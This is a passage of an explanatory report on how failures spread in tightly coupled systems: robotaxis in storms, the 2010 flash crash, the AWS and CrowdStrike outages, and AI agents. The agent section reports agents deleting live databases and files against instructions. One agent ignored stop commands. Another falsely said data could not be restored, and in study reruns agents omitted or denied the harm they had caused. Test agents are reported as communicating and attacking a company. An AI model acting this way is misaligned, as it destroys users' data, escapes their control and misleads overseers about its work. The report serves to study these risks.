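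The 30-second target for answering calls is achievable. On 20 December the dispatchers' calls took up 156 minutes of a period of about 300, enough to keep one line busy about half the time, and most of that was spent on hold. A few employees reserved for that line could have answered nearly all the calls immediately, however long the cars' own queue was. But the rule does not limit the time taken to clear the road. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car. The ambulance crew had already reached Waymo and was waiting for a field team, so a faster answer alone might not have helped them.

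### Robotaxis and flooding

Marking a blackout on the map does not help a car facing a flooded street. In May 2026 a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo paused service in five southern cities that month, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reports that it also tightened its limits on driving in bad weather.

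On 18 November a storm brought 58.7 millimetres of rain to central San Francisco, the most on that date since 1918. Waymo robotaxis stopped at the edge of floodwater or in it. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor's count of at least five stranded cars. One car stood at a flooded junction with a passenger for half an hour before remote staff got it into the right-hand lane. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) suggests that Waymo now prefers a car to stop when it is unclear whether the water is passable, which keeps the passenger dry but blocks the junction. Robotaxis are usually designed to stop when they cannot continue safely, but *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists many cases in which stopping shifted the danger to other people.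 In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023.

Waymo had five stranded cars, far fewer than in December. It had watched the forecast, put fewer cars on the road and suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. The two events differ too much to show how much of the improvement came from these steps. Waymo went further on 23 November, when it stopped the whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms and the year's highest tides arrived. It had also paused service for a flash-flood warning on Christmas Day 2025, five days after the blackout, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

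The number of cars that could stop together is growing. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars on 30 November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per mile as its software improves, and on ordinary days it probably will. But in an emergency, the number of agents it needs depends on how many cars run into the same problem at once.

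Companies can pause service before a storm because it is forecast, but an earthquake comes without warning. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. Backup staff could not help if the mobile network had also failed, a possibility Smith raised after the blackout. Waymo says that a car without a connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might need such places at once, on streets also used by fire engines and people leaving the city.

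## What happens when software acts faster than people can follow?

The queue of stranded robotaxis in San Francisco grew over hours, so Waymo had time to suspend its service earlier than it did. When programs act on one another directly, a failure can spread before anyone knows it has begun. A US stock market crash in 2010, a faulty update to security software in 2024 and an outage at Amazon's cloud service in 2025 all spread this way. The damage happened within seconds or minutes, and recovery took from 15 minutes to 11 days.

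### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary.

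The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against falling share prices. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

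At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier order, when it used some manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

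High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they started trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading raised the volume, which the sale program used to set its speed. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program's target for the next minute is to sell 2,700. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, although no additional investor wants to buy. At the peak of the crash, 95% of trading was a reaction to other trading, according to a study cited in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution*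 (2017).

Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then so few buy orders remained that small sales moved the price sharply. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, described a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

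### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a further cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers' orders could therefore collect while the price stood still. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

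After the pause, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. It sold them in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. These sales did much less harm than the earlier ones because buyers had returned.

The pause did not cover shares, and the worst share prices came after it. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after sudden price moves. This was sensible for each firm, since a strange price may be a data error, but many paused at about the same time while sellers kept selling. Staff then had to work out whether the data were sound, how much their firm could lose, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading but could handle only part of their usual range of shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

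Some sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", token prices that firms post only because they must quote something. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Most shares were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

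The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and let orders build up, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers from a market that stayed open.

### Disputes over the cause of the 2010 crash

Researchers broadly accept the feedback between falling prices and disappearing buyers. They disagree about how much the large sale mattered.

CME Group, which ran the futures market and had reason to defend it, argued that the order was legitimate and small. Its reply, quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), put the sale at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "basically unremarkable". But according to the official account, there had been only two single-day sales of that size or larger in the previous 12 months, and total volume is a poor measure for comparison when traders are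 passing the same contracts back and forth.

A better comparison leaves out the traders who were only passing contracts on. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some longer-term investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net and others bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000. The program sold about 35,000, which is more than the gap. Without the program there might have been no gap, though some of the buyers may have bought only because the price was falling.

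The data firm Nanex raised a stronger objection, which *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises. Nanex found that the program never sold to waiting buy orders, so it did not push the price down directly, and that it made most of its sales after the low. The official figures support the second point, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the time of the pause. But the program had sold 35,000 contracts before the low, and even a seller who waits for buyers uses up some who would otherwise have bought from someone else.

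Traders normally link markets by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, so a seller in one market can reach buyers in all of them. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen writes that these links broke down before the crash and left the large seller dependent on local buyers. Yueshen and Albert Menkveld estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in those conditions, and they regard it as a victim. The broken links explain why there were so few buyers, but a large sale could still have caused the crash.

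In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using every recorded E-mini order, timed to the millisecond. They found little or no link between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements, and concluded that a nervous market and a large sale were enough to explain the crash.

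Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last buy orders ahead of slower traders. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) add that these traders' programs behaved the same way when prices fell as they did on other days. This work supports the official account but does not confirm it independently, because the regulators based part of their account on the paper's first draft. The CFTC later cut off academic access to the relevant data, and outsiders have never seen the trading programs.

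Even the effect of the pause is somewhat uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of share trades were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Prices recovered just after these reports were first labeled as delayed, which was also shortly after the pause. The pause is the simpler explanation, and it may have made it possible to correct the data, but the two effects cannot be separated using a single event.

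### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer open new connections to its DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a timing fault.

Programs find DynamoDB by its name, and the internet's address system, DNS, translates that name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines change constantly, so AWS uses software to update the addresses. One program, the planner, writes new plans. Three copies of another program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night two of them collided:

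1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it, and met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans. The second enactor applied one of them everywhere and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
3. The first enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
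4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, and the main address was left empty.

Once the active plan was gone, no enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair its own mistake. AWS ran multiple enactors to protect against the failure of one, but this redundancy also made the collision possible.

Engineers took 50 minutes to find that the addresses were the problem, and restored them at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. They also had to repair some of their own tools, which the outage had affected. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. The support system had moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account-checking service if requests to that service failed. Instead, the service returned wrong results, which the bypass did not cover, so the support system locked out legitimate customers.

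### How the recovery overloaded other services

AWS declared the event over at 2:20 p.m., so about four-fifths of it came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

Customers' virtual servers run on physical machines. A management program holds a short-term lease on each machine and renews it every few minutes, which it can't do without the DynamoDB database. Servers already running kept working throughout the outage, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS could not start new servers on machines without a lease. When the database came back, the program had to set up leases with a huge number of machines at once. Each attempt took so long that it timed out before it finished, and the program added another attempt to the queue.

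Such a program can be busy and achieve nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it must set up 6,000 leases, can handle 200 attempts a minute, and abandons any attempt more than 10 minutes old. In the first 10 minutes, 2,000 attempts succeed. The other 4,000 expire, and new attempts join the queue behind them. If the program still has to work through the expired attempts, that takes 20 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too. Emptying the queue solves the problem because the program can then complete 2,000 fresh attempts in the next 10 minutes.

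AWS's engineers eventually did much the same. They had no established procedure and tried several remedies cautiously to avoid causing more damage. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. The queues would not have cleared by themselves, unlike the robotaxi backlog in San Francisco, which could shrink once requests fell below the staff's capacity.

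The backlog then spread to another program, which had to send network settings to all the new servers. As a result, some servers went into service before their settings arrived. A program that checked servers for AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, found these new servers faulty, then healthy, then faulty again. It kept removing and restoring them, and the extra work slowed the checks. The delays set off an automatic failover, which treated failed checks as a sign of broken machines and took capacity out of service, including healthy capacity.

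At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered. AWS also disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault. In both cases the automation was acting on incorrect information about the system, and while it ran, it could undo the engineers' repairs or repeat the damage.

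Accounts differ on when the outage ended. Converge Digest, reporting before the full summary, gave 3:01 p.m., but some customers' data warehouses did not recover until 4:05 a.m. the next day. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike tests new versions extensively. To respond quickly to new kinds of attack, it also sends out small files of detection rules, which the installed software reads as data.

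CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a fault in one set of rules, whose definition listed 21 fields although the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. During testing, and in the first rules that customers received, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The company's validation program checked each new file against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. Neither the tests nor the validator detected the missing value, and the fault stayed hidden for months.

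On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file without releasing it in stages. The file contained a rule that required CrowdStrike's Windows software to check a 21st value. When Windows next sent the software a notification of the relevant kind, the software tried to read that value, reached past the end of its list, and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million Windows computers were repeatedly crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

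Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The software loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded a correction. People usually repaired a computer by starting it in a restricted mode and deleting the file. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8 million computers would take 2 million hours, or a full week's work for 50,000 people.

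The diagnosis was much faster. On the same day, CrowdStrike wrote a patch to check the number of fields. But CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) put the number of Windows installations online at just over 97% of its previous level on 24 July, and about 99% on 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These figures make the repair look faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If a quarter of all installations had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean about one in eight of the crashed computers was still down after nearly six days.

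### Comparing the speed of failure and repair

The times below run from the start of each failure, except for the market, where the repair time runs from the low point.

| | Time to spread | Time to understand | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, 2010 | About 4½ minutes for the steepest fall, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds | Nearly five months until the official report; researchers still dispute the cause | About 15 minutes for most shares |
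| AWS, 2025 | Immediate for new connections to the database | 50 minutes to find the source | 2 hours 37 minutes for the addresses; 14½ hours for most services |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | At most 78 minutes, until the company withdrew the file | The same day | Nearly 6 days to reach 97% online; nearly 11 days to reach 99% |

The times depend largely on what AWS and CrowdStrike chose to publish about their own failures, but the differences between the columns are too large for small errors to matter.

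In each case, the first damage happened before people could have stopped it. AWS's engineers did well to find the source in 50 minutes, but new connections had failed immediately. Only automatic action was fast enough. It helped in the futures market but made things worse elsewhere, such as when trading firms' systems withdrew together and when AWS's failover removed healthy machines.

The time needed for repair depended mostly on what the failure left behind, and less on how soon people understood the cause. The market recovered months before anyone had an official explanation, while CrowdStrike knew what was wrong on the first day and its customers still needed more than a week. The price crash broke no machines, so trading could return to normal once buyers came back, although investors who had sold at the bottom could still lose money. AWS had expired leases and a long backlog, but its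 engineers could deal with them centrally. CrowdStrike's customers had millions of separate computers that could no longer receive a correction the way they had received the fault.

People therefore had the most influence before and after the fast part of each event. Beforehand, they decided to sell without a price limit and to send a file to every customer at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, which slows the spread enough for someone to notice a fault. Afterwards, engineers had to decide what to switch off and in what order to bring services back. At AWS, they had no procedure to follow and took nearly two hours to find a way to clear the first queue.

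## Do AI agents make the coupling tighter?

The programs in the Amazon and CrowdStrike outages followed rules written by engineers, who could read them afterwards and find the mistake. An AI agent is harder to inspect. It is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person's command for each. Agents tighten the coupling when their owners let them change live systems directly, because this removes the time a person used to spend typing, checking or hesitating. They can also loosen it, for example by fixing a fault at night before anyone is awake. The evidence for tightening is stronger because it includes incidents and controlled experiments, while the case for loosening is still mostly argument.

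### What an agent changes

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model produces a next step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

AI agents use general-purpose tools. A thermostat can only switch a heater, but an agent with a command line can do whatever its login permits, from editing a file to deleting a database. A test copy of customer records may be unconnected to the live records until one agent holds the passwords for both.

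Nobody has written down what an AI agent will do in each situation. The same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and a small change in wording can change the result, so one successful test proves little. Mistakes can also build up over a long task. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nothing corrects errors, a 50-step task goes entirely right only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Agents can often notice a failed step and try again, so the real figure should be higher where errors show up quickly, as they do in programming.

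Agents take instructions in ordinary language from people and other agents. An agent will usually act on a vague or mistaken instruction, whereas a conventional program rejects a message in the wrong format. An agent can also lose an instruction. A researcher at Meta asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, explain that the software shortened its record of the long session and lost the instruction not to act. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. According to Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, it ignored stop commands from the researcher's phone until she ended the process by hand.

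Finally, many agents run on the same few models. A company's hundred agents may all use the same model, so a single flaw in it could cause them all to fail.

### Incidents and disputed accounts

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company introduced automatic separation of development and live databases. According to NDTV, Masad also said that users could restore existing backups with one click, and he promised a refund and an investigation. The backups limited the damage only because Lemkin did not rely on the agent's answer.

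Amazon disputes the best-known case. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 occurred after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system, and it deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second event entirely false.

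The two accounts are partly compatible. Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer involved had broader permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment. But excessive permissions cause harm only when someone or something uses them, and Amazon did not explain in its statement which action caused the interruption. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which puts a slow step back into the process.

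Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of its engineers to use the tool every week. In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* described a briefing note from the retail business. The note listed AI-assisted changes among several factors in a "trend of incidents", so we can't tell from it how many of those incidents AI caused.

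Later cases were faster. In September 2026 a developer asked Anthropic's agent Claude Code to repair software using copies and to leave the original files alone. An old test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent wrote a clean-up script that protected the links but not the folders beneath them. The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer admitted to having no proper backup. This account rests on one Reddit post, since deleted. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes a deletion that took nine seconds, though the article wrongly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, the tool involved. Nobody can notice, understand and stop a deletion that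 quickly, so only limits set beforehand could have helped.

### Agent error, permissions and safeguards

Calling all of this "AI error" hides two other faults, which people can correct without changing the model.

| | The agent's error | What it could reach | The missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Deleted live records during a freeze | The live database, from development work | Separate databases |
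| Amazon, 2025 (Financial Times account) | Deleted a live environment to solve a problem | Everything the engineer's broad role allowed | A second person's approval |
| OpenClaw emails | Deleted emails without permission | The inbox, with the power to delete | A stop command that worked from a distance |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Followed links into the live files | The live project as well as the copies | A backup in another place |

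Agents can have excessive permissions without making any error. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers whose agents could reach live databases and who had switched off approval of individual commands because the interruptions slowed their work. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables that the developers had made and intended to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. However, no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. A review that counted only harmful incidents would have missed this danger.

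Most recorded harm fits this picture of ordinary work going wrong. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and analysed 199 of them, excluding, for example, those they could not verify. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. Agents most often acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or used powers that nobody checked (21). *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also reports that the most consequential of 547 confirmed failures in public records of software bugs happened during ordinary tasks.

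Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase probably reflects wider use of agents and more press interest, as well as any change in risk. Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble.

### Rebuilding the incidents

An incident report can't show whether another agent would have made the same mistake, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions. Almost every version had a control that differed only in lacking the hazard blamed for the incident. In the Replit case, software tests used the live database in the hazard condition and a temporary database in the control. Agents based on five current models from four companies did each task three times in each condition, and ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred.

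The agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% without it. These are not rates for everyday use, because each situation contained a hazard that had already led an agent to cause harm. Rebuilding an incident also means filling in details that the reports leave out. The researchers could not reproduce the Kiro deletion, and they attribute this to the lack of detail in the reports about the session before it. In the Replit case, the models deleted live records in about half of the sessions. When the researchers ran two of the models in their companies' own products, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three attempts each.

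Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the versions, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Switching suppliers would therefore change less than removing the hazard. Newer models may still do somewhat better. On the 63 versions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could run, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

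The researchers then tested why the agents failed, using the situations in which a model had caused harm most often. Without any change, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Repeating the user's rule lowered the rate to 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence cut it to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the other models still caused harm in up to 62%. In Leveson's terms, many of the agents had a wrong process model, and better feedback corrected it. This doesn't explain every case, since DeepSeek's model took the harmful step in 22 of 49 harmful sessions even though the hazard was visible to it.

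### How errors spread in teams of agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, which pass on their results as text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. Its measure of error amplification estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, on a scale where a single agent is set at 1.

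| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separately; another program joins the answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | All discuss the task until they agree | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and some also exchange messages directly | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | Each reports to a coordinator, which checks the results | 4.4 | 285% |

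Although independent teams had an error amplification of 17.2, they failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%. Error amplification had no significant link with success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. A coordinated team scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but independent teams scored 70% lower on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may coordinate better.

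A coordinator does not always contain errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection that passes from agent to agent. In its experiments, errors quickly reached the whole team when the agents were highly connected or worked through a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised teams. In the simplest version of such a model, where each agent listens to k others, takes over an error from each of them at rate β and drops it at rate δ, the number of mistaken agents changes each round by a factor of about:

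1 − δ + βk

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, for example, an error dies out if each agent listens to two others (a factor of 0.9) and spreads if each listens to five (a factor of 1.2). Adding connections can make a shrinking error grow, even though no agent has become less careful.

The results for coordinators are compatible if a coordinator catches workers' errors but spreads its own. Suppose nine workers each do one piece of a task and get 10% of their pieces wrong, an average of 0.9 wrong pieces per task. A coordinator that catches 80% of these leaves 0.18. If it also gives a wrong instruction in one task out of 20, and this spoils all nine pieces, it adds 0.45, for a total of about 0.6. The team makes fewer errors than it would without a coordinator, but most of them now come from wrong instructions that spoil all nine pieces at once.

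*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out that teams of agents may adopt and correct errors in quite different ways and still end with the same result. A company that checks only the finished work could therefore trust a team whose agents correct nothing, if their errors happened not to affect the result. The paper proposes testing how each agent responds to an error and then calculating how the whole team would react.

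The wider claim that agents could set off cascades across companies or public services rests mainly on analogy. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) borrows the idea of cascading failure from power grids. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses invented scenarios, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market all move the same way and destabilise prices. The 2010 stock market crash makes this plausible, but neither work measures how likely it is. Agents have formed unplanned links in at least one real case. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test found a way to communicate, and some of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

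### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a second model to check the first works as a backup only to the extent that the two fail independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

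Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, one of them the now outdated GPT-4o, on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the original variance:

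ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging three models with ρ = 0.77 leaves 0.77 + 0.23/3 ≈ 0.85 of a single model's error variance, so the typical error shrinks by only about 8%. It shrinks by 32% for three people with ρ = 0.2, and by 42% for three fully independent forecasters.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong answer may be more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this. Each model answers hard science questions five times. The researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer and compare that count with the number expected from the other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

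Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base design. Choosing different suppliers therefore helps somewhat, just as using different makes of generator reduces the risk that they all fail together.

These studies use questions with known answers, and the results may differ for an agent's actions. Checks by another model can catch faults. Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model and automatic tests review 26 incidents they had rebuilt. The reviews rejected all 8 faulty ones, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones, which created a lot of extra work.

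### When AI finds faults faster than people can test repairs

AI can tighten the coupling even when no agent touches the live system. In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, as did an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked the outages to badly applied security patches. No technical report supports this explanation yet, but officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. AI models had been finding software flaws quickly, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed.

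A team that can test 40 patches a week but receives 100 must leave 60 flaws open or install 60 patches untested. Faster discovery of flaws uses up the time available for testing, which is the slack in this process.

Experts whom Forlini interviewed disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called it a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall. If he is right, the pressure to patch is temporary, but companies that install untested patches in the meantime still risk the serious failures they want to avoid.

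### Agents as first responders

The strongest reason to expect agents to loosen the coupling is that they can watch a system constantly and respond within seconds. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that agents handle faults first and call a person only when they meet something new, with the evidence already collected. This would add slack where people are scarce.

Suppose a disk will be full in 30 minutes, and an engineer needs 25 minutes to wake up, log in, find the cause and clear some space, which leaves a margin of 5 minutes. An agent that does the job in 3 minutes raises the margin to 27. If the agent instead tries for 10 minutes, fails and then calls the engineer, 20 minutes remain and the engineer will be 5 minutes too late. If the agent's findings save the engineer 10 minutes, the engineer finishes with 5 minutes to spare. But if the failed repair has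 also doubled the speed at which the disk fills, only 10 minutes remain, and the engineer is 5 minutes late even with those findings.

Hochstein (2026) worries about this last case in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicting that agents will fix many faults until a complicated one defeats them and their attempts make it worse. People would then have to understand both the original problem and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents kept making more. In October 2025, Amazon's engineers had a simpler version of this problem with a program more predictable than an agent would be. They had to switch off the automatic failover, which was removing healthy machines.

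The quality of the handover also matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the agent left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with one of OpenAI's models. An engineer who relies on such a message is much like the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments indicated that an open valve had closed. It would be safer to take over using records of the commands themselves.

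Engineers may also come to an incident with less practice, the irony that Bainbridge described in 1983. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that average repair times will fall but that the hardest incidents will take much longer to fix, because engineers learn how a system fails by dealing with routine faults. Kalache recommends regular exercises with simulated outages, which Kalache's employer, Rootly, has helped to develop. Neither Hochstein nor Kalache offers data, and the fall in detection after Polish doctors began using AI in colonoscopies was in a very different job.

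A company could test Kalache's prediction with its own records, but it would need to look at more than the average incident length. Suppose that 95 of 100 incidents are routine and take 30 minutes each, and the other 5 are hard and take 4 hours each. The average is 40.5 minutes. If agents cut the routine incidents to 5 minutes but the hard ones now take 8 hours, the average falls to about 29 minutes, even though the most damaging outages last twice as long.

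## Do complex, tightly coupled systems really have more accidents?

The fear that AI agents will fix small faults but make a rare, complicated one worse resembles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Researchers have argued over that theory for forty years but have seldom tested it quantitatively. The few tests suggest that more complex plants have more trouble than simpler plants of the same kind. They do not show that accidents are inevitable, and the safety record of airlines counts against the strongest version of the claim.

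### What "inevitable" means

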